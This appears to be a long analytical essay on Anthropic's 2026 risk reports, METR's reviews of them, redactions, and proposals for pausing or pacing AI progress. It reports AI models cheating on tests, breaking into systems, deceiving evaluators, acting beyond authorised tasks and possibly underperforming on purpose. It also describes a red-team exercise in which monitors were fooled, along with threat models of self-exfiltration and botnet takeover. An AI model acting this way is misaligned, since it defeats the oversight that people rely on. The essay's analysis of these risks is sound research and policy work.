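A risk report is a company's published case that the risks from its models are acceptably low, whereas interviews and open letters record the views of individual researchers. Anthropic has published several long risk reports and outsiders have checked them, so it is possible to test whether at least one developer judges its own risks well.

### What a risk report argues

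The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July requires the company to explain how its models might cause a catastrophe, what it does to prevent this, and whether the benefits to the world justify the remaining risk. Catastrophic risks here are the most severe ones, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. Anthropic's 186-page report of August 2026 covers misaligned AI, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. It assesses the models that existed on 15 July, including Model 2, which the company did not plan to release.

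The chapter on misalignment is a good example of the reasoning. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the company considers the misalignment it already knows about, unknown misalignment that would affect a model in many situations, and unknown misalignment that would appear only in particular ones. It breaks each of these risks down into

chance that the misalignment exists × harm it would cause × share of the harm that nobody prevents.

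Anthropic then defends eight claims about these quantities, graded in words such as "unlikely" and "low". The first is that its models probably lack strong covert capabilities, because they are bad at reasoning without writing it down and at disguising what they do. Together, the claims imply a very low total risk, but Anthropic rated it "low" to allow for uncertainty. Its previous rating was "very low", and Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents when it raised the rating.

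Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, reviews each claim and disagrees with two. The first is that Anthropic's safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe even from unknown misalignment that affects a model everywhere. Mowshowitz replies that if such a fault had escaped every test, Anthropic would be badly wrong about its models and probably wouldn't have guarded against it. The second is that Anthropic has considered enough ways for a disaster to happen. It lists eight, such as a model planting weaknesses in code, poisoning the training data of later models or copying itself to outside computers. Mowshowitz points out that having answers to these eight gives little assurance about a danger Anthropic hasn't thought of. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did much of their damage as a by-product of cheating on a test, which doesn't fit the list well.

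He also doubts that Anthropic would notice if a model went badly wrong, because the company overlooked its own models' break-ins until OpenAI's disclosure prompted a search.

### Who checks the reports

METR began reviewing Anthropic's assessments in 2025. It read unredacted drafts of Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a "very low but not negligible" risk of sabotage, and agreed with that conclusion in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In March 2026, METR reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 and found most of the evidence clearly presented (METR, 2026).

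A review's usefulness depends on what the reviewers can see. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report, and they call their review relatively lightweight. Reviewers in that position can judge whether a conclusion follows from the evidence a company offers, but they have little chance of finding out that the company measured something badly or left something out. Anthropic could also have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. The reviewers made minor changes in response to its comments and kept their conclusions.

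In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says Anthropic wants evaluators who understand its systems about as well as it does, hold no shares in the company, and don't depend on it for money or operations. METR took no payment for its study of Anthropic's acceleration, though it got free use of Anthropic's models. Bot Mutiny reports two complications. One member of the METR team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Halfway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached a conclusion on it.

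METR acknowledges that it could lose future access if it criticises a company's redactions, so even a financially independent evaluator can depend on a company's permission to continue its work.

In one of the most useful checks, according to METR (2026), a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic posing as a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming, as they can read a model's written reasoning. METR therefore thinks current models would find the monitors very hard to beat. This supports Anthropic's claim that it would probably prevent serious harm, but only while models have to write down their plans.

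Anthropic also had Claude review the misalignment chapter. According to Mowshowitz, Claude warned that a company that knows what it will measure may end up improving the measurement instead of the model. This is a fair criticism, but Claude can't independently review its own safety. Under Anthropic's own policy, once AI does much of the research behind a risk assessment, the company should consider whether the AI has manipulated the evidence.

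### February 2026: a sound conclusion from weak evidence

Anthropic argued in its February 2026 *Risk Report* that Opus 4.6, or any less capable Claude model, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Its models did so well on most of its autonomy tests that the tests could no longer rule much out. The case therefore rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff members, as METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains.

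METR did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse and the questions were poorly framed. METR's earlier research had also found that people give unreliable answers to such questions. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". The argument considered only full automation, although AI could speed up research to a dangerous degree well before automating all of it.

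The missing answer makes little numerical difference. Suppose all 16 people had said that the model could not do a researcher's job. Even if Anthropic had picked them at random, up to 17% of its staff might have disagreed, at the 95% confidence level. With 15 answers, that limit rises to 18%. The more serious problem is that, in either case, a sizeable minority could have seen the model do things that the others had not. Still, a company that is careful with its evidence shouldn't count a missing answer as a reassuring one.

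METR says it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion on the report's evidence alone. It accepted it because more evidence had appeared since the release of Opus 4.6. METR's own tests suggested that the model could not do the work, and nobody had publicly reported it automating research in any important field. So Anthropic was right, but some of the evidence for its conclusion was not available when it published. METR recommended larger surveys with finer answer options, and other evidence that would give earlier warning. It also published an updated review because it expected Anthropic to revise the report.

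### August 2026: just below two

By August the question was no longer only whether Claude could replace researchers. Anthropic's July policy has a threshold for automated research, which the company can reach in either of two ways:

1. **Replacement.** Its models could fully substitute for all its research scientists and research engineers, at no more than five times the cost.
2. **Dramatic acceleration.** Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the earlier rate, and automated research is plausibly a substantial cause, so that progress would probably accelerate further if the trend continued.

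The earlier rate here means both the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest rate it sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. Progress has to be twice as fast as both, so that one year brings as much as two years used to. In the policy's example, a normal year makes training nine times as effective, threefold from more computing power and threefold from better methods. A year at double that rate would make it 81 times as effective (9 × 9). Making researchers twice as productive is not enough, because progress also depends on other things.

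Anthropic said in the public version of its August report that AI was making its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). METR also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was a speedup of just under a factor of two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

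The public statement wasn't false, because it matched Anthropic's best guess, but it left out the uncertainty, which was the most important part of the estimate. A reader would have thought the threshold was some way off, when Anthropic privately thought it might already have passed it.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed what METR calls the early warning threshold. Both can be true, because a company reaches an early warning threshold before its models can do the worst damage. Anthropic seems to have been right about the danger at the time, but less reliable about how close it was to the point where it had committed to being more careful.

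That same week, Anthropic told prospective shareholders in its share-sale filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who had not seen the redacted evidence, concluded that the company had already crossed the threshold after she read METR's separate estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

Cotra's reading is reasonable, but the public figures aren't enough to confirm it. If the errors in METR's main estimate of 1.9 follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, its confidence interval implies a little over a one-in-three chance that the true factor is above 2. The evidence Anthropic redacted may justify more confidence. On the other hand, the policy requires a comparison with the fastest earlier stretch, and METR warns that Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow. The word "expect" in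 the definition supports her reading, because a company whose factor is 1.9 and rising, with no obvious bottleneck ahead, should expect to reach 2 even if it hasn't yet observed it.

By Mowshowitz's account, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5 on Anthropic's general index of capabilities, or about a month of progress. But on a test of how well models could substitute for the company's researchers, it scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5. Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic hadn't bothered to give Model 2 many general skills because it was only for internal use. If so, a company could build a model that was much better at research while its general index hardly rose. Anthropic would then have to rely on the substitution test to notice, but a model could speed up research a great deal before it could replace all the researchers.

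The judgement matters partly because it affects how much outside checking Anthropic faces. Once the threshold is reached, the company's plan calls for at least one disinterested outside expert to review its risk reports. Mowshowitz notes that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, could have asked for an external review of the August report but had not. METR reviewed the report anyway. Its verdict on the July models came 113 days after the date the report covers. If progress were twice as fast as before, those 113 days would bring as much progress as more than seven months at the earlier pace.

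### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's November publications, but METR could disclose any removals and say whether its conclusions depended on the missing information. In its study of acceleration, METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but not most of the key evidence behind them. METR listed the kinds of missing evidence in a table, including intermediate measurements, estimates of how fast Anthropic's methods are improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

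Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

People who worry about a race should take that reason for the redactions seriously, since publishing a list of Anthropic's best methods would speed up its rivals. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's business, and an outsider can't tell which purpose a particular one serves. The reason is more convincing for a description of a training method than for a figure showing how much faster the work has become, although a rival could learn something even from the figure. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but thought them acceptable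 in return for getting the study at all.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argued in September that outsiders need more than an evaluator's verdict. She thinks AI companies' claims about loss of control are too imprecise to verify or disprove, so checking them is less urgent than producing better evidence. If investigators publish their evidence, other companies can copy what works, independent scientists can join the debate, and readers can tell whether an evaluator is tough or friendly. In her view, METR came fairly close to this level of openness in its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. It fell much further short in November, when METR itself said that readers had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal.

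One way round the conflict is to show the evidence to people who have some power to act and no competing product. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Officials could then read the full findings without rivals seeing them, as long as nothing leaked.

### Other companies' thresholds

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have thresholds for the same danger in their safety frameworks but define them differently. The table compares Anthropic's July 2026 policy with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025.

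| Company | Threshold for speeding up research | Threshold for taking it over |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Progress doubles, plausibly because of AI | AI can replace all research staff at up to five times the cost |
| OpenAI | AI is as useful as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | A superhuman research agent, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
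| Google DeepMind | AI has made progress substantially faster than its historical rate | AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a comparable cost |

The same discovery could therefore lead to different announcements. If each company found that its models were improving twice as fast as in 2024, OpenAI would be well short of its upper threshold, which is a fivefold speed-up. Google DeepMind would probably have to say that it had crossed its lower threshold, since an earlier version of its framework gave a doubling as an example. Anthropic would be exactly at its threshold. OpenAI's lower threshold is based on whether its AI is as good as a mid-career engineer, not on the pace of progress, and a company could argue about that for a long time.

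Outside reviews also differ. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. It examined whether AI agents used inside the companies might set themselves up to run without permission. METR says the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise. So redactions on the scale of November's are not inevitable, though the pilot assessed a different risk, and assessing it may reveal less about how to build better models.

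METR has also tested particular OpenAI models before release. When METR assessed GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI answered what METR's *Progress Report* (2025) calls an assurance checklist. The answers made METR more confident that its results were not misleading, which could happen if, for example, the model deliberately did badly. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research later spent three weeks inside OpenAI and found vulnerabilities in the system that monitors its internal agents. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected the working system, but METR has not verified this.

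Testing a model or its monitors directly can reveal faults that nobody would find by reading a report. But a company that publishes a written argument, as Anthropic did, commits itself to reasons that other people can criticize. METR could fault the February survey only because Anthropic had said how much it was relying on the survey. A company that publishes less of its reasoning gives reviewers less to fault, so a longer list of known errors is not by itself evidence of worse judgement.

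### How badly people misjudge AI's help

METR had good reason to distrust a staff survey. In early 2025 it ran a trial with 16 experienced software developers working on open-source projects they knew well, and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each of 246 tasks. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%. In fact, they took 19% longer when they were allowed to use it.

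They therefore overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5 (1.19 / 0.80). If Anthropic's staff made an error of the same size in March 2026, when the median respondent reported a fourfold gain from AI, the true gain was about 2.7-fold, close to Kwa's estimate from the amount of code they wrote. The match may be a coincidence, since the trial tested weaker models on different work, but it suggests that self-reports can be informative even when they are badly wrong.

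Starting in August 2025, METR (2026) repeated its trial of how AI affects developers' speed. Developers who had taken part in the first trial took an estimated 18% less time to finish tasks with AI, with an uncertainty range from 38% less to 9% more. Developers who were new to the experiment saved only about 4%. But between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. AI probably helped most on those tasks, so the trial likely underestimated its benefit.

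Experiments that could replace self-reports become harder to run as AI becomes more useful, because it is harder to find people willing to work without it. A company could require its own staff to work without AI on randomly chosen tasks, but it would lose some of their output. For a company in a race, that loss would be greatest just when the results mattered most.

The error in the first trial also wouldn't make a company look safe, since staff who overestimate AI's help make automated research seem nearer than it is. The February report concerned a different question, whether a model could do a researcher's whole job. People who know every detail of a job may notice each thing the model can't do and underestimate how much their company could do with it. METR sensibly recommends using several kinds of evidence, since a survey, a test score and a count of finished projects are less likely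 to all be wrong in the same direction.

### Allowing for a flawed argument

Even a careful report can contain a mistake that nobody has found. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg (2010) explain how to allow for this in *Probing the Improbable*. When an argument yields a very small risk, the chance that the argument itself is wrong may be much larger than the risk it yields. The full estimate is

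(chance that the argument is sound × risk if it is sound) + (chance that it is unsound × risk if it is unsound).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company reports a 0.1% risk of catastrophe. Its reasoning has a 5% chance of being unsound, and in that case the risk is 10%. The total is

0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 10% ≈ 0.6%,

or six times the figure in the report. Most of it comes from the possibility of error, so further work on the original calculation would achieve very little. If the company lowered its own figure tenfold, to 0.01%, the total would still be 0.5%. Halving the chance of an unsound argument would reduce it to 0.35%. Once the reported risk is this small, a good outside reviewer is worth more than another decimal place.

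Ord and colleagues give the example of Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954. The designers assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute to the explosion. It did, and the bomb was about two and a half times as powerful as they predicted. Checking their arithmetic would not have revealed the error, which was in an assumption.

Anthropic's August report also depends heavily on the assumption that its models lack strong covert capabilities. The company acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this were wrong. A model that could hide its reasoning might both pass the alignment tests and get past the monitors. Multiplying each safeguard's chance of failure to get a tiny overall risk would then be a mistake, because a single fault would weaken all of them.

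Developers also make some errors because they don't notice what is happening. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, writes that the August report disclosed an eleven-month period in which filters against biological weapons were not running on exchanges with contractors. Anthropic downgraded its February verdict as a result. A reviewer who had read only the February report could have agreed with every step and still not known that the filters were off.

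A weakness of the correction is that someone has to supply the two extra numbers. If the risk under an unsound argument is 1% instead of 10%, the total in the example falls from about 0.6% to 0.15%. An unsound argument can also have a true conclusion, as the February report did. People will choose the figure for the unsound case according to how dangerous they already think advanced AI is, so the formula won't make them agree. But it does show that a reader shouldn't adopt a company's tiny estimate just because she can't find a mistake in it.

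### Reasons to understate and to overstate

A company has several reasons to make its risks look small. If it admits that it has crossed a threshold, it may have to pay for stricter safeguards and accept more outside review, and it may worry customers and regulators. Cotra points out that employees gain much more than outsiders from going faster, while outsiders would suffer just as much from a loss of control. Even an employee who wants to be accurate may accept a reassuring result more quickly than an alarming one.

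But alarming claims can be profitable too, which is why critics dismissed the warnings that followed Coxon's resignation as marketing. Warnings can also attract staff who want to work on something important.

The statement in Anthropic's share filing could serve either purpose. Shareholders can sue a company that hid a serious risk from them, so its lawyers have good reason to mention a threshold it might soon cross. A buyer could also read the warning as a promise of rapid progress. The phrase "may imminently meet" is therefore weak evidence of exactly what Anthropic believed. It does show that in November the company was not confident that the threshold was far away. The filing also gave investors a more alarming account than the company had given the public in August.

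Since the motives point in both directions, the errors are more informative. The missing survey answer, the neglect of partial automation, the public wording in August and the unnoticed gap in the biological filters all made the risk look smaller or further off than the evidence justified. No reviewer seems to have caught Anthropic exaggerating a danger in these reports, although METR was looking for weak evidence of any kind. These are a few cases from one company, and some may be ordinary carelessness. Still, a reader who wants to correct for Anthropic's bias should assume that the company will be somewhat slow to say it has crossed a threshold.

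Anthropic's candour counts in its favour. It disclosed the problem with the filters itself. By Mowshowitz's account, it also disclosed that it had trained directly on misaligned behaviour in a production run and had once failed to monitor agents with access to sensitive resources. Mowshowitz was sceptical of the reports at first but now thinks he was wrong, because Anthropic has revealed much that it could have kept quiet. A company interested only in looking safe would not have published these things or raised its own risk rating.

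METR's agreement that the risk of catastrophe was low is also reassuring about the models of 2026, but it is weaker evidence of Anthropic's good judgement than it seems. Those models probably weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe by automating research, so a company that wrote "low" in every report without assessing the risk would also have been right each time. Anthropic's judgement will face a harder test when a model's risk is high, and by then the company may be relying on that model for much of its research.

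## What developers have done as their own warning thresholds came near

A developer has to do little under its safety policy while its models are too weak to trigger the most burdensome requirements. By November 2026 this was no longer true of Anthropic, which told investors that it might be about to reach its threshold for automated research. Companies' actions near such thresholds are better evidence than any essay of how much the risks they describe affect their decisions.

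### Anthropic's promise to pause

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted AI models into safety levels, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. More capable models needed stronger safeguards against misuse, theft and escape. Anthropic said it would stop if it became able to build stronger models before it could provide those safeguards, and would not resume until it had caught up. It also said that a catastrophic risk from other companies' models would not make such a risk from its own models acceptable.

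Anthropic loosened this last rule in 2024 and dropped the promise itself on 24 February 2026.

| Version | When Anthropic would stop | What rivals could change |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if safeguards fall behind | Only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe, could loosen the rules |
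| May 2025 | "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard", the third level of protection | Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival went ahead without equivalent ones |
| February 2026 | It will delay if it has a clear lead, or if every close rival has strong safeguards and its own are weaker | In any other situation, it makes no promise to stop |

The February conditions apply to models that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams. Suppose that Anthropic and a careless rival are both about to build such a model, and neither is clearly ahead. Anthropic would not be committed to a delay, because it has no clear lead and not every rival has strong safeguards. Most people in the debate fear this kind of race, and the new policy restrains Anthropic least in it.

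Anthropic justified the change by arguing that the world's safety depends on what all developers do. It said that if it stopped while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. One executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

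When Anthropic (2026) announced the new version, it described what it had learned from experience. It had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would be a clear event that could persuade other companies and governments to act. But once its models began to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, it could no longer argue that the risk was low, and it couldn't show that the risk was high either. Stronger models were available before longer laboratory studies finished. Some of the safeguards it had in mind for later levels might be impossible for one company to put in place alone. RAND, a research organisation, had described security that could stop the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

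In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) writes that he led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy and had pushed for it for about a year. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years, and he saw no way to have the required security ready by then without pausing, possibly for years, or making a comparable sacrifice. He says this put distorting pressure on the company's risk assessments, because admitting that a model had crossed a threshold would have required such a sacrifice.

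This is a good reason not to make promises that nobody will keep. It is also an admission that the consequences of crossing a threshold can affect whether a company thinks it has crossed one. The problem continued in August, when the threshold for automated research no longer required Anthropic to stop. The company still left out of its public report its private view that it might already have passed the factor of 2.

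### Whether Anthropic broke its word

Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, but many people had understood it as binding. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong. Habryka says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in advance so that it couldn't give in to temptation later. Hubinger once publicly scolded a sceptic for doubting that the conditions for a pause were clear.

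In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Hubinger replied that he had meant the text was clear, not that Anthropic could never change it. He added that he had always hoped governments would turn such policies into law, and that his hopes for the policies depended on this, but he now thought it extremely unlikely. Another commenter wrote that people had made career decisions because of the promise. Karnofsky suspected there was some truth in this but was surprised by how few specific examples he had seen.

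Some critics still think dropping the promise was right. Habryka calls the old policy unworkable and says Anthropic should never have published it, but he also says people who break promises should answer for it. He would like the company to stop building stronger models and campaign for a general pause, though not because of the old policy. Mowshowitz credits Anthropic for announcing the change early instead of waiting until a model was ready for release.

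Williams and Freund, researchers at the AI governance organization GovAI, say in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that they first viewed the new policy negatively but became more positive. They point out that Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards and added risk reports and a public list of safety goals. But they think the company is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that rivals who copied its policy may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own.

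Anthropic wrote in February that the situation it feared, in which it paused while less careful companies continued, "has not yet arisen". It already had competitors when it promised to pause, and Karnofsky says he already knew that sufficient regulation was unlikely. The change was that the rule might soon require a pause. Anthropic therefore gave up the rule before it ever had to pause under it. The timing is strong evidence that the company won't stop competing because it has reached a threshold it set itself, though not that it ignores risk when precautions are less of a burden. Anthropic revised the policy four more times by 8 July, so each version is best read as a statement of what the company intends at the time.

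### Two delays in late 2026

Reuters reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorised. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. That month, it said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

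An alignment test therefore changed a commercial decision in a very competitive market. But the delay was short, and a delayed release affects customers more than it affects self-improvement, because a company can withhold a model from the public and still use it to write code for the next one. The release of GPT-6.2 also doesn't show whether OpenAI corrected the underlying fault or only trained the next model to pass the test.

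Anthropic delayed at an earlier stage, moving the training of its next model from November to January to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up the model. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports Amodei as saying that no safety or security incident prompted the delay. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts the delay at six weeks or more.

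Anthropic's delay is closer than OpenAI's decision to what people who want a slowdown are asking for, because it postponed the training itself. Anthropic may still lose less than six weeks of progress, since researchers can keep improving their methods in the meantime and use them in the later run. Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day Amodei announced the delay along with several other proposals. One morning's trading proves little, but investors evidently did not think a delay this long would ruin the company.

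### A pause by one company

A single developer can pause immediately, without a treaty or anyone's permission. It would lose revenue and probably its place at the frontier. Anthropic thinks such a pause would achieve little, because another company would take the lead and the world still wouldn't have a process for deciding what to do next.

That argument leaves out how a pause would affect others. Williams and Freund think it would be a credible signal that Anthropic takes the risks seriously and could push others to act together. A company that gives up billions of dollars is harder to dismiss than one that publishes an essay. Karnofsky agrees that pausing alone to "sound the alarm" might one day be the best choice, but he thinks a company that did so before it had convincing evidence would seem to be raising a false alarm. Such evidence may not exist until it is too late to be useful,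 in which case the company would have to decide before it could prove its case.

The Future of Life Institute has demanded that Anthropic stop pursuing self-improvement, but Anthropic could still train and sell models while people led the research. If AI has doubled Anthropic's pace, a year without that help would bring only as much progress as six months with it, and a rival with the same help would gain six months on Anthropic. Current leads are a few months, so Anthropic would probably fall behind within a year. But it would keep most of its staff, customers and safety research for some time, which weakens the claim that stopping this work alone would leave the company powerless.

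Christiano, now on OpenAI's board, wants a pause until alignment and security are in a much better state. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months. If he is right about the timing, a few months' lead is worth little to a company that doesn't know how to use it for safety.

### A pause that others can verify

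Anthropic would rather pause only when other developers at or near the frontier verifiably pause too. Each company would then keep its position relative to the others. Several well-funded companies in different countries would have to stop under the same conditions and agree in advance on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who decides.

The hardest part is checking that everyone has complied. Inspectors can count missile silos, but a training run uses general-purpose chips in an ordinary-looking data centre, and a company that carried on in secret could get ahead of those that stopped. Anthropic says that detecting a violation would be much harder than with other technologies, and that proving compliance is harder still. It cites the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as proof that rivals can build a system of checks, but adds that such systems took decades to build,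 which is longer than AI developers have.

Self-improvement would be harder to check than large training runs. Much of the work is AI agents writing code and running small experiments, which may look much like serving customers from outside a data centre. An inspector would probably need access to the company's records.

Some critics doubt that Anthropic wants such a pause. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* quotes the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who thought in June that Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed. Anthropic's promise to stop when others do requires nothing of the company until there is a way to check that they have stopped, so the best test of its sincerity is how much it does to create such checks.

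### Amodei's pacing plan

In September 2026, Amodei proposed slowing down without stopping. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says he was convinced because AI had begun to speed up its own development across the industry, and because the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a large group of agents might do. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable but equally misaligned group could use a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, to take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

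His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier developer admits them on an ongoing basis, so that they can check whether it keeps its commitments.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Governments would have to help, because competition law generally restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products.
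3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. This step makes the others easier, because a company is more likely to slow down if someone trustworthy can confirm that its rivals have. But it doesn't slow anything by itself, and Anthropic left the steps that would do so open for others to join.

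Amodei also says he opposed a pause in 2023 because models were then too weak to deceive people or act for long on their own. Studying them to prevent such behaviour would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. Researchers can learn much more from present models about what can go wrong. He thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger if developers used the time for alignment. In Bostrom's model, it is also better to pause late, when there is a capable system to study. Waiting for the most informative moment is risky because nobody can recognise it in advance, and companies will by then have invested more in continuing.

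Amodei writes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated industry-wide steps similar to embedded evaluators. Advocating these steps is weaker than requiring them, and in his second essay, on 30 November, he asked for a law.

### What Amodei wants in law

The law Amodei outlines would require companies to assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or begin using one internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and the government could block both public releases and internal use. The power to block internal use matters most for self-improvement, because the models that do the research may never go on sale. The law would also require embedded evaluators. Amodei also wants "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement" and rules to moderate the pace of the whole industry.

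He argues that nobody should rely on large technology companies to regulate themselves, because a single company that defects could endanger everyone. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes him in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* as saying that states should be free to set stricter rules in most areas and that companies should remain liable for harm if they fail to take reasonable care. The Future of Life Institute had complained that an earlier, leaked draft bill from Anthropic would weaken state efforts.

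Democrats, who take control of Congress in January 2027, have promised to make AI a priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto any regulation they pass. If he is right, the companies' voluntary steps may be all there is for some time.

### How a speed limit would work

Amodei's main idea for a speed limit is a waiting period during which a company may not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones. Parekh reports, citing Reuters, that Amodei suggests a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day period for itself as an experiment, starting when it finishes training any model that advances the frontier.

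The delay is shorter than the wait, because researchers can still use the previous model. If research goes *b* times as fast with the new model as with the old one, a wait of *w* days sets the next generation back by

*w* × (1 − 1/*b*)

days, as long as that generation takes longer than the wait to develop. The values of *b* in this table are invented:

| Research speed with the new model | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
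|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times as fast | 2 days lost | 10 days lost | 15 days lost |
| 1.5 times as fast | 5 days lost | 20 days lost | 30 days lost |
| 3 times as fast | 9 days lost | 40 days lost | 60 days lost |

The rule therefore holds developers back little while progress is gradual and more when each model is a much better researcher than the last, which is when people most need time. It also gives staff time to examine the new model before it affects its successor. Two weeks is very short for this. Anthropic took about two months to correct its first reading of Claude's break-ins, and METR spent eleven weeks studying the company's acceleration. A period of 60 to 90 days would have been enough for the first investigation, and one close to 90 days would have been enough for the second.

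Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day wait almost absurdly inadequate. He had compared the industry to a car driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and understood Amodei to be proposing a slowdown to about 50. He now thinks the proposal is closer to 85, and that the driver should stop. Even if dangerous AI is six generations away, as he optimistically supposes, six waits would total only 84 days, and the resulting delay would be even shorter. His criticism is fair if the aim is to slow progress substantially, but two weeks is more useful as a test of whether a company can enforce such a rule on itself.

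A law would also have to define several things that Anthropic can decide for itself in an experiment:

- **Which models have to wait.** A rule based on a general capability index might have let Anthropic's Model 2 start work at once, because its strength in research hardly showed there.
- **When training ends.** A company that updated its model a little every week might never have one that was "significantly" better than the last.
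- **What counts as improving future models.** Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, and the same tool may serve both safety research and capability research.

A limit on the pace of the whole industry would also need a measure of progress. Anthropic's capability index has recently risen by about 29 points a year. If that is 1.9 times the old pace, as METR estimates, going back to the old pace would mean a limit of roughly 15 points a year. But a model trained mainly to do AI research could stay under that limit, so regulators would also need tests of AI research ability, run by people other than the developer.

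Narayanan, a computer scientist who doubts that an intelligence explosion is near, thinks regulators should instead focus on the closed loop in which AI improves itself without people. He considers this more important and easier to regulate than the amount of computing power or superintelligence as such. Companies could keep automating individual tasks as long as people kept enough points of control over the whole process. Anthropic already reports what share of its research Claude carries out at different levels of autonomy, so a regulator could cap the share at the highest level and have embedded evaluators check the figures. The cap would have to count only real decisions as human control, since otherwise a company could comply by having someone approve every proposal without reading it.

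### The Sanders and Casar bill

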